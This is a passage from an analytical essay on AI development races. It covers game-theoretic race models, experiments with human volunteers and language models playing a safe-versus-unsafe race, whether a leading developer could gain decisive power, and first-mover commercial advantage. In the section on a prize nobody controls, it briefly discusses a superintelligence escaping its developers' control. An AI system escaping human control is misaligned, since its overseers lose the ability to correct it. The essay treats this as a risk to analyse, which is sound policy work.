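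In that long race, unsafe conduct is collectively better up to a risk of 50%, so between 25% and 50% the model's developers are more cautious than is best for them as a group. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in that range to raise "social welfare", which in their model means the developers' average payoff. The conclusion therefore doesn't apply to AI that can harm customers or the public, and neither does the claim that a risk below 33% is worth taking in a short race.

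Monitoring is weaker here than in Fudenberg and Koh's models. A developer that others catch being unsafe loses its income for that round but keeps its chance at the prize. In a short race, this penalty barely affects its choice because it can still win the prize. Frequent detection does make unsafe conduct rare in a long race.

### Unequal competitors

In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues model the same race on networks, where developers compete only with their neighbours. Little changes if everyone has the same number of neighbours, but if a few developers have many and most have few, unsafe conduct becomes less common at almost every combination of speed and risk. They suggest that regulators could therefore influence a whole industry by concentrating on a few firms.

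Their simulations use populations of 100 to about 1,000 developers, who differ in their connections but not in their ability. The few companies at the frontier of AI nearly all compete with one another, which is closer to the original model. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* is more informative about unequal capability. It is also less encouraging, because a developer with a narrow lead may wait for its rival, but one with a large lead keeps going.

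### Shared harm and uncertain risk

In an appendix, Han and colleagues assume that a setback also hurts the unsafe developer's rival, and they find that the thresholds for a short race don't change. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a safe developer that has lost a short race has almost nothing left to lose in a disaster. They also assume that the chance of losing everything is the same with two unsafe developers as with one. If each had its own chance of causing a disaster that ruined both, unsafe conduct would stop being collectively worthwhile at a risk of 18% instead of 33%.

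In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster harms both firms, so the leader has a selfish reason to slow down. But, as in the race-to-the-precipice model, only the leading firm can cause a disaster, so letting the follower go at full speed may be more dangerous than it is in their model. Their model also has only two firms, each of which can punish the other by racing. With three firms, two that were keeping to the pace would have to abandon it to punish the third.

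*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises existing models of AI races for focusing on winner-take-all contests and ignoring the social setting. The criticism about the social setting applies to both the short race of Han and colleagues and the pacing model. The criticism about winner-take-all contests applies to the short race, but much less to the pacing model, where both firms earn money throughout.

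Both models also assume that everyone knows the risk. Two firms can keep to a safety threshold only if they agree where it is. If one firm places it higher than the other does, the first will move ahead believing it is still within the threshold, and the other will see a breach and start racing.

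## Experimental races with people and language models

Experiments can show whether people respond to a rival's unsafe move with one of their own, as the conditional developers in these models do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paid volunteers to play a race much like the one that Han and colleagues had simulated. Both hypotheses they registered before collecting data failed. The claim in the title is one of the weaker results from analyses they chose afterwards.

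### A race for two pounds

Each volunteer ran an imaginary company that competed with one other for "technological supremacy". Every round, both chose at the same time between safe development, which moved their company 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the average race should last nine rounds. Whoever had gone further by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and a tie split the prize.

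Players also earned a small number of points each round. Two safe players got 1 point each, and two unsafe players got 2 each. If one player was safe and the other unsafe, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe one got 0.6.

A player who won or tied after making unsafe moves could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. Losers kept their small earnings however many unsafe moves they had made. The probability of a setback was the share of the player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, someone who won after moving unsafely in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

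In a nine-round race, a player's average earnings in points would be:

| | 10% group | 60% group | 90% group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| One unsafe move against an always-safe rival | 109 | 103 | 99 |

In the two riskier groups, a pair did far better by staying safe than by racing. But a player could win the whole prize at little risk by making a single unsafe move against a safe rival, and raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made that move only slightly less attractive.

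### The predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 finished. The researchers predicted that the 90% group would play more safely than the 60% group. Instead, from the second round on, the two groups chose unsafe development almost equally often, 56.4% and 55.8% of the time. At that rate, a winner in the 90% group had about an even chance of losing everything.

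They also expected people's general taste for risk to influence unsafe play. Before the race, each volunteer picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70. The choice did not predict how often the volunteer played unsafely.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing the first results. It played unsafely 64.0% of the time, which was barely significantly different from the other groups. The three groups took part on different dates, so participants were not randomly assigned to a risk level. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. The difference is no longer significant in regressions that adjust for nationality, age and sex and account for the pairing of players.

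### What predicted an unsafe move

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns in the sequence of moves and found that the rival's last move was the most robust predictor of whether a player moved unsafely. In their fullest regression, its coefficient is 0.607 (*p* = 0.002, where *p* is the chance of finding a link at least this strong if none existed). If a player who had just moved safely and was about level with the rival had a 50% chance of moving unsafely after the rival moved safely, that chance would rise to about 65% after the rival moved unsafely.

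The evidence about falling behind is weaker. A one-step lead has a coefficient of −0.296 (*p* = 0.048), which would lower a 50% chance of an unsafe move to 43%. Leaving each player's first choice out of the regression changes the coefficient to −0.238, which is not significant (*p* = 0.113). Both figures apply only when both players have just moved safely. For a player who has just moved unsafely against a safe rival, the coefficients in the fullest regression add up to +0.17, so a lead goes with slightly more unsafe play.

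Falling behind could still matter more than this suggests. Unsafe moves put a player ahead, so habitually reckless players tend to be leaders, which hides any caution that a lead produces. On the other hand, the rules gave trailing players a reason to be reckless that was unrelated to fear. A player who was sure to lose gained 1.4 points a round by moving unsafely and risked nothing, because only winners could suffer a setback. Weak teams in the race-to-the-precipice model take the most risk for much the same reason.

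Exploratory results like these are weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because researchers who try enough comparisons will find some that look significant by chance. A crude correction for ten attempts multiplies each *p* by ten, giving 0.02 for the rival's last move and 0.48 for a lead. The evidence for the rival's move is also weaker in the kind of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance, where its coefficient is 0.28 (*p* = 0.057). That regression gives each pair its own baseline, so it may remove some of the influence that two players had on each other early in the race.

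People also often copy their opponent's last move in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, which have nothing to do with technology. This makes the experiment's result about copying easier to believe, but it means the copying may not be specific to races.

Every volunteer had one rival and the same prize, so the experiment could not show that competition itself makes people reckless. Showing that would require a comparison group that played alone or for a prize both players could win. Fernández Domingos and Han's proposal to reduce competitive pressure is reasonable, but they did not test it.

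### Trailing contestants in earlier experiments

In the tournament experiments that Fernández Domingos and Han review, which go back to 1987, people often took more risk when they had little chance of winning, when risk improved their standing relative to others, or when the contest was closer to winner-take-all. The effect varied with the rules, with gender and with whether people had won or lost earlier contests. Taking a risk can make sense for someone who is likely to lose anyway. For example, an ice hockey team that is a goal down in the last minute will often replace its goalkeeper with an extra attacker, even though this usually fails.

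These experiments make it more plausible that a trailing developer would gamble. They are less informative about safety, because they seldom combined a risky choice that speeds up progress with a danger that grows each time that choice is made. The closest precedent that Fernández Domingos and Han cite is Zizzo's repeated patent race with uncertain progress, published in 2002.

### Seven language models in the same race

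In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues reported how language models played this race against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and 54% for its GPT-5.4-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for its Claude Opus 5, and 73% to 83% for three of Google's Gemini models.

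The models also differed in how they responded to risk. For five of them, Pham and colleagues give the share of unsafe moves at each maximum risk, based on ten races per figure. The figures for people come from the human experiment and leave out the first round:

| | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
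| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |

Claude Opus 5 almost always played unsafe at the lowest risk level and almost never at the highest. Its overall unsafe rate of 33% implies that it also played safe nearly always at the middle level. If both players must either always play safe or always play unsafe, this is the better choice for the pair at each level, because mutual unsafe play has a higher payoff only when the maximum risk is below about 13%. People did much worse by that standard. But Opus 5 played only against copies of itself, so the experiment did not test whether it would stay safe against a rival that raced.

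GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average but didn't play like people. Pham and colleagues identified eleven common patterns in the first five rounds of the races, and people used all eleven. More than half of GPT-5.4-nano's games fitted none of them, while every game by Opus 5 fitted one of two. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people did next, but it predicted very little of what either OpenAI model did. Only Claude Sonnet 5 clearly resembled people in this respect. If researchers used one of these models as a cheap substitute for human volunteers, their results would depend mostly on which model they picked.

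The models' play also depended on their instructions. Pham and colleagues told some models that the executive they were playing was cautious or fond of risk. Unsafe play was 50 to 98 percentage points higher with the boldest description than with the most cautious one, depending on the model. In people, risk tolerance, as measured by gambles, had almost no relation to unsafe play. The two results are not really comparable, because a description in a prompt works more like an instruction than a personality trait.

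Races with three to five players provide little evidence on whether more rivals make a race more dangerous. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time with three, four and five players, while GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe 84%, 87% and 84%. Payoffs and prompt length also changed with the number of players, so even a clear trend would have been hard to interpret.

It is also uncertain whether the models followed the game. The human volunteers had to pass a comprehension test, but Pham and colleagues ran their detailed check on a small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B, which was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the state of the race after a new move only 22% of the time. This result is a poor guide to a much stronger model such as Claude Opus 5, but it shows that a model can produce sensible-looking moves in a game it isn't tracking.

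### Intelligence Rising

People who study AI policy have also explored races through role-play. The best-documented example is Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game in which teams usually play two governments and two technology companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reported that a full session takes four to five hours. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among AI projects without seeing the other teams' choices. A facilitator then works out the results.

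*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) described the first patterns from its role-play games. In almost every game, players put as many resources as they could into more advanced AI, even when its value was unclear and earlier advances had proved destabilising. Cooperation on safety was often necessary for a good outcome, and was easier to arrange if it began early or if players recognised a common threat, for example after a major accident. This is a more hopeful result than in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, where a limited disaster could speed up the race.

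Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, drew on 43 later games, played between September 2020 and July 2024. According to Axios, they found that companies generally ended up racing, and that companies often neglected safety internally while stressing it to governments. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system. International agreements also emerged repeatedly, though players often tested how robust these were.

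These observations come from interviews with the game's three senior facilitators, who were recalling almost 200 hours of play. One purpose of the game is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, so the facilitators were judging a game they ran partly to teach people about those risks. The designers made research staff scarce to create competition, and they sped up technological progress, partly for drama, so any race that emerged was partly a product of the rules. No comparison group played under gentler rules. Avin and colleagues also found that few players knew what the head of a technology company or an AI laboratory cares about or can do.

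Role-play has some record as a forecasting method. Avin and colleagues cite research in which people who acted out a conflict together predicted the real decisions much better than people who only imagined themselves in someone else's position. But those researchers could compare their role-plays with what the real parties had done. Intelligence Rising mostly explores events that have not happened, and Avin and colleagues encouraged players to try some unlikely actions, so the game is better at suggesting what could go wrong than at estimating how often it would.

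### From players to companies

Unlike an AI company, a volunteer racing for £2 knows the exact odds of a setback, has no reputation to lose and harms nobody else. A company's decisions also pass through managers, lawyers, safety staff and investors. It is not obvious whether these differences would make a company more or less careful than a volunteer. The experiment leaves out harm to others, which is central to the race argument. People might take more care if their recklessness could hurt a stranger, or less if a stranger bore most of the harm.

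Students and online volunteers are more useful for testing a theory's assumptions about behaviour. At its main settings, the evolutionary model behind the task predicts that unsafe play in the 90% group will fall to 1.9%. People played unsafely more than half the time, and the model comes closer only if its simulated players behave far more randomly. The model missed by this much even though players knew every payoff, so its exact risk thresholds are a poor guide to companies that have to guess their payoffs.

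A more informative experiment would vary the competition, for instance by letting second place keep half the prize, and would recruit people who make such decisions for a living. Senior officials, at least, are willing to take part in exercises about AI. Fifteen to twenty of them played cabinet members in each of three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). Those exercises were about responding to emerging AI risks, so they did not test how officials would behave in a race.

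## Whether the first developer would gain decisive power

Unlike the volunteers who raced for £2, governments and AI developers have to guess what winning is worth, and some of them think the winner could end up ruling everyone else. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as one large enough for "complete world domination". If winning the AI race would bring that much power, a government has a reason to take risks that no commercial market would justify.

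The usual argument is that AI will speed up AI research, that faster research will widen the leading developer's advantage, and that the developer will use this advantage to gain military or economic dominance.

### How AI research by AI could widen a lead

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could do the same. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) works out what such an explosion would require.

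In a common model, an AI's capability *A* increases at a speed of *kA*ʳ, where *k* is a constant. Capability doubles at regular intervals if *r* is 1, at ever shorter intervals if *r* is above 1, and at ever longer intervals if *r* is below 1. When *A* measures how efficiently AI researchers use computing power, *r* equals 1 + λ − β. λ is at most 1 and falls when researchers duplicate one another's work, while β rises as good ideas become harder to find. Each doubling is therefore faster than the last only if λ is larger than β.

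The pace of progress depends heavily on the exact value of *r*. Suppose capability takes a year to double at first. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last, and capability is doubling every month after about seven years. If *r* is 2, which would require no duplication and no shortage of ideas, it reaches that rate in less than two years.

Ord objects that this model treats progress as continuous, when each AI needs time to design and train its successor. Capability can approach infinity in a finite time only if this *generation time* shrinks toward zero, which Ord thinks highly unlikely. But a lead can widen quickly even if the generation time never changes. Suppose each generation takes three months and adds the square of its capability, so that capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. The leader's advantage over a rival three months behind on the same path would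 grow from 2 times to 3, 7 and then 43 times.

### What a three-month lead is worth

When capability doubles at a steady rate, the leader's advantage is 2 raised to the power of the lead divided by the doubling time:

| Lead | Capability doubles every year | Every three months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 1.2 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| Seven months | 1.5 times | 5 times | 128 times |

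Whether an eightfold lead is decisive depends on what is eight times greater. In spring 2026, CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, compared OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had tested. By its overall measure, GPT-5.5 had about 12 times the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 96% on a test of advanced science questions, against 90% for DeepSeek, and 71% on a hacking test, against 32%. The gap in hacking might matter much more to a military than the gap in science.

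The leader also has limited time. A rival three months behind reaches the leader's present level in three months, however large the factor gets. By then the leader must have used its advantage or found a way to hold the rival back.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that decisive power may require a huge gap in AI capability, such as level 30 against level 15. They say advocates of racing seem to imagine a level at which AI can defeat anything weaker, including AI from the level just below. If a huge gap is needed, the first developer would gain decisive power only by getting far ahead of its rivals.

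### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether a leading country could become dominant through economic growth alone, without fighting anyone. Today, a country that is eight times as rich as another stays eight times as rich if both grow at the same rate. But if AI can do both mental and physical work, a country can spend its output on more AI workers, which produce more output. Larger economies may then grow faster than smaller ones.

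In Forethought's simplest model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Suppose one trading bloc starts with 60% of world output. By the time its economy has grown tenfold, the rest of the world's has grown only 2.5-fold, and the bloc has 86% of world output. When its economy has grown a hundredfold, it has 98%.

The bloc has to start with more than half of world output, because otherwise everyone else could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter, but together with its allies it already has more than half. Forethought points out that Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and estimates that a similar rise would take the United States alone to about 70%. No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade might temporarily reduce a country's output to a third of its previous level, but a country whose economy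 would soon be doubling every year might accept that.

Growth would eventually hit the limits of technology, and then others could catch up. But a leader could make its position permanent by taking unowned resources, especially in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. Forethought is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of those resources.

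The argument is explicitly speculative, and most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth much. It also leaves out war. If rivals could see themselves becoming irrelevant, the leader would have to keep them from attacking in the meantime.

### Followers can copy

A follower can avoid repeating the leader's work by reading what the leader publishes, stealing a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), or *distilling* the model, which means training its own model on the answers the leader's model gives. According to Forethought, OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1 made similar systems much easier to build. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that the US government's science adviser has accused Moonshot, a Chinese developer, of distilling Anthropic's models.

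The first developer could quickly lose its lead if a rival stole its model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level scale of security, on which only the highest level would stop a well-resourced state that made stealing a model a top priority. In 2025, experts generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3. Developing more capable models may also get more expensive as returns to computing power and data diminish, while copying remains cheap.

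A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replies that copying would become much harder once AI did the research, because few or no people would know the important secrets, human spies could not join a workforce of AIs, and the leader's AI could strengthen its defences against hackers. The commenter thinks a head start of years would then be enough for even a small nation to outgrow the world, and a head start of months might be. The leader could also stop selling its best model, which would prevent distillation but give up the revenue. Anyone who stole the model would still need chips to run it, and with a tenth of the leader's computing power they could run only about a tenth as many copies.

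Forethought finds the most convincing objection to its own argument to be that others could copy the leader's technology. It tentatively concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the others, but only through a large, coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. American companies would be competing to sell that technology abroad, and most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. Copying is therefore a strong objection to the idea that an ordinary commercial lead would become decisive, but a weaker one if a government takes over the leading project and restricts access to it.

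### Factories take time

New weapons and robots have to be built in factories. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who consider it rather unlikely that states could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. Military strength depends largely on having many of the most important weapons, such as drones, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow.

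Forethought gives the example of a company that briefly monopolises advanced AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. If the company acquires $1 trillion and has nine months before a rival catches up, its capital must double every month to reach $512 trillion and overtake the rest of the world. Forethought estimated that, soon after AGI arrives, physical capital would take about a year to double. At that rate, the company would have $1.7 trillion after nine months.

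Forethought later added that faster doubling was more plausible if the company had already gone through a software intelligence explosion. Some military advantages also don't require factories. A cyberattack can spread in hours, and better planning can make existing forces more effective. So slow production makes a quick conventional conquest unlikely, but doesn't rule out a sudden attack on the computers that a rival's forces depend on.

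### Nuclear forces could survive

A country that can still destroy its rival's cities is hard to dominate. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not change this, because it would neither allow a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear state nor provide a perfect defence. The target could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its control systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. The attacker could never test the whole plan in advance.

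A first strike must be extremely reliable to destroy an entire nuclear arsenal. If a country has 200 warheads in separate places and an attack destroys each one with 99% probability, the chance of destroying them all is only 13%, assuming failures are independent. Raising that chance to 90% would require destroying each warhead with about 99.95% probability. But failures might not be independent, because a single cyberattack on the launch system could disable every warhead at once. This is why disconnecting the control systems matters.

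*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* replies that people guessing what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. This is a fair warning against confidence, but it doesn't show who would win. The same warning applies to the attacker's leaders, who would have to risk their cities on a plan they could neither test nor fully understand.

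Nuclear weapons also wouldn't prevent economic dominance. They can deter an invasion, but a government can hardly threaten nuclear war over a rival's rapid economic growth. Even if Fearon is right, a state might attack because it *believes* its deterrent is about to fail. Karl Mueller makes this point in another chapter of the book, and the section on beliefs about falling behind covers it.

### Rivals can act before the lead matures

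Katzke and Futerman see sabotage as one of the dangers of a race, but the threat of sabotage might also prevent one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities" and will disable any project that threatens to create one. They expect this threat to deter such projects, much as the threat of retaliation deters nuclear attack, and call this *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM).

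*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes ways a state could sabotage a rival's AI project, from cyberattacks and corrupting its models to destroying its data centres or chip supply. It cites the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear project and the cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean ones. These examples show that states do sabotage dangerous projects, but Germany and Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, and North Korea built a bomb anyway.

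The threat deters only if each side can see what the other is doing and can stop it. Both conditions could fail when they matter most. An AI project could use its own AI to find and fix its security flaws, and better algorithms could let it train advanced systems without huge, conspicuous data centres. If capability were doubling every month, a rival might have only weeks to notice and respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore expect deterrence to slow AI for a while but not permanently. If cyberattacks stopped working, missiles would be the only remaining threat, and a false report about a data centre could start a war.

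*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* acknowledges that it is also hard to picture the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless, but notes that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. If the leader in the race sees even a modest chance of an attack, a decisive lead has less expected value, and the leader has a reason to reassure its rivals.

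In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race or slow it. A country that could survive being second for a while would have less reason to race or to strike first.

### Inventing a technology is not the same as using it

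Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain power mainly by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy, and that inventing it first matters less. In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States rose further because it had more engineers who could put new machinery to use across many industries. On this view, a country that was six months behind in AI but quicker to adopt it could gain more power than the leader.

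The spread of a technology from the laboratory to a country's own farms and factories is different from the copying between countries that worries Forethought. Both reduce the value of being first, but a leader that kept its secrets would still have to get its own hospitals and shipyards to use the technology.

The slow adoption of earlier technologies may be a poor guide if AI can carry out much of its own adoption. Electric motors couldn't redesign factories or train staff, but an AI able to do all mental work could do much of both, so adoption might take years instead of decades. Laws, old machinery and reluctant managers would still slow it down, and if the economy takes several years to change, a rival three or even twelve months behind would have plenty of time to respond.

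### A prize that nobody controls

A developer gains nothing from a superintelligence that escapes its control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue from this against relying on an intelligence explosion to win. The explosion would widen the lead, but it would also give people less time to notice and correct a dangerous system, so the leading country itself would be less likely to hold the power at the end.

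Suppose racing raises a state's chance of arriving first from 50% to 70%, but lowers the chance that the winner keeps control from 90% to 60%. The state's chance of winning and keeping control falls from 45% to 42%. Its rival's chance falls from 45% to 18%, and the chance that nobody keeps control rises from 10% to 40%. A state that thought its rival's victory was as bad as extinction would care only about the small drop from 45% to 42%. Almost anyone else would consider racing much worse than not racing.

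Racing also makes the control problem harder to solve. If it makes AI advance twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaces it. And tests that reveal a danger are of little use if competitive pressure keeps the developer from stopping.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, draws the opposite conclusion from the same danger. He argues that a country with a healthy lead can use some of it to work on safety at the critical moment. In the race-to-the-precipice model, a team with a wide enough lead can take full safety precautions, which supports part of his argument. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* replies that the plan assumes China would not attack first and that Washington would choose to use its lead for safety.

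Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is in nobody's interest. They start from a prisoner's dilemma and lower two of its payoffs. A state gets less from a mutual race because of the risks, and less from racing alone because decisive power is uncertain. The resulting payoffs for one state are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 (was 4) | 1 (was 2) |

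They say racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but with these figures racing never does worse than holding back, and it does better if the rival races. A state with any doubt about its rival should therefore still race. Only the order of the payoffs is meant to matter, though, and a small further change would help their case. If racing alone were worth 2.5, a state should hold back when it was more than 67% sure that its rival would too.

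Their argument also depends on making it less attractive for a state to race alone, which they propose to do through agreements with checks and penalties and through carefully limited deterrence. They decline to say what a state should do if its rival were certain to race regardless, because they consider that scenario unrealistic. Their case is therefore strongest against starting a race, and much less complete as advice to a country that thinks it is already in one.

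### How large the leads are

The leading American AI companies have similarly capable models. At the end of 2025, the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored 154, 152 and 150 on an index of general capability published by Epoch AI, a research group. According to Epoch AI, the top score had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the four-point gap between first and third equaled about three and a half months of progress. The margins of error overlapped, so the order of the three was uncertain.

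Estimates of the American lead over China vary more. Epoch AI has measured how far Chinese models trail, and has compared *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that the UK AI Security Institute had made a similar comparison of hacking skills. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so comparing open-weight models with closed ones partly measures the American lead.

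| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Chinese models and the US frontier | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own results, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier | About 2 months |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average |
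| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking skills | 4 to 7 months |

CAISI's figure is more credible than DeepSeek's because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and some were private, so DeepSeek could not have trained on those. But the size of the gap also depends on how it is measured. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, explains that companies release models in jumps, and an analyst can measure the gap to the next model above, to the next one below or between two trend lines. The 4-month gap in the table, for example, was also a gap of 8 index points, which would take about seven months to close at 14 points a year.

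In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 seemed to erase the American lead. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had overtaken Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's leading models, on a popular ranking, at 40% lower cost. But The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models when the British and American institutes tested its ability to exploit security flaws. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could increase China's lag to nine months.

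Some reports give the gap between the US and China as a percentage instead. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cited 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. These percentages can't show whether a lead is decisive, because a small difference in score can take many months to close.

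China also has many more developers near the frontier than the United States. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American champions with dozens of Chinese companies. Disabling or outspending one Chinese company would not secure an American lead.

### What a decisive lead would look like

The size of a lead in capability depends on both the lag in months and the pace of progress, so a lead of the same number of months can become far more powerful if progress speeds up. If China remained seven months behind and the frontier sped up from 14 points a year to 14 points a quarter, the gap would grow from about 8 points to about 33. The gap can grow even as the lag shrinks. If the lag fell from eight months to five and a half while progress doubled in speed, the gap would still grow by more than a third.

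The clearest warning that the first developer was gaining decisive power would be followers taking longer to match each new model, even though they could still study it and buy chips. That would suggest the leader's AI was improving faster than others could copy it. By mid-2026 the evidence suggested that followers were instead taking less time to catch up in hacking skills, with open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

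Decisive power would also have to be visible outside benchmarks, and neither the economic nor the military signs of it have appeared. A leader on its way to economic dominance would be approaching half of world output, or doubling its factories and robots in months instead of years. A leader on its way to military dominance would be able to find hidden submarines or shut down its rivals' defended networks.

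Fudenberg and Koh describe a lag between building a model and deploying it. A leader could hide such an advantage during that lag, and the public gap would then look steady or even shrink. Evaluators given access inside companies, as METR was by four of them, would also need records of how long each generation of models takes to build the next and how much of that work people still do.

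## What being first is worth commercially

A lead of a few months looks too short to bring decisive power, but it may be long enough to win customers. Researchers have spent decades studying the commercial value of being first in other industries, and AI companies' financial accounts now allow a rough estimate for theirs.

### Pioneers and imitators

*First-Mover Advantages* (1988), by Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery, describes how a pioneer can stay ahead. It gets more practice making the product and can secure scarce inputs before anyone else wants them. Its customers may find switching a nuisance, or stick with a name they trust because they can't easily judge the alternatives.

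These advantages also exist in AI in some form. Customers' requests show a developer where its model fails and what to train next. Skilled researchers and chips are scarce. Anthropic told prospective investors that demand would be "limited principally by the availability of compute", according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. In the third quarter of 2026, the company bought $5.0 billion of computing power under short-term contracts, at a much higher price than it pays under its multi-year ones, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. But a developer gets cheaper chips by ordering early, which it can do while testing its models as slowly as it likes. Releasing a model early helps it get chips only by bringing in money to buy them.

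Lieberman and Montgomery also described the disadvantages of going first. An imitator can learn from the pioneer's research and mistakes for much less than the pioneer spent on them, wait to see what customers want, and adopt a newer technology while the pioneer is still tied to an old one. Distillation makes copying a pioneer's work unusually cheap in AI.

Most early studies found that pioneers did very well, with average market shares of around 30%. Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis showed in *Pioneer Advantage* (1993) that these studies were flawed because their databases covered only companies still in business and they let managers decide whether their own company had been a pioneer. If half of all pioneers fail and the rest average a 20% share, the true average is 10%, but a survey of survivors will find 20%. People also tend to mistake successful latecomers for pioneers. Many think Pampers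 was the first disposable nappy, for example, although Chux had been on sale for decades before it.

Golder and Tellis instead used reports written at the time, covering about 500 brands in 50 product categories. They found that 47% of pioneers had failed and that pioneers' average market share was 10%. The companies that led these markets early in their growth did much better, and they had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. Most of the products were consumer goods that changed slowly, so we can infer little about AI from the 13-year gap. The finding does show that the first company to sell something may not be the one that profits from it.

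### A race for a patent

A patent protects the winner from imitators, so patent races show how firms behave when being first really does matter.

Suppose a patent is worth $100 million. Each firm pays $5 million to keep a laboratory open, and its chance of winning the patent equals its share of the firms' total additional spending on research. If there are *n* equal firms, each does best by spending $100(*n* − 1)/*n*² million on research, and expects to make $100/*n*² million before laboratory costs. With four firms, that is $6.25 million each, which covers the $5 million. A fifth firm would reduce it to $4 million, so the fifth stays out. Together, the four firms spend $95 million, including laboratory costs, and only one of them wins the $100 million patent.

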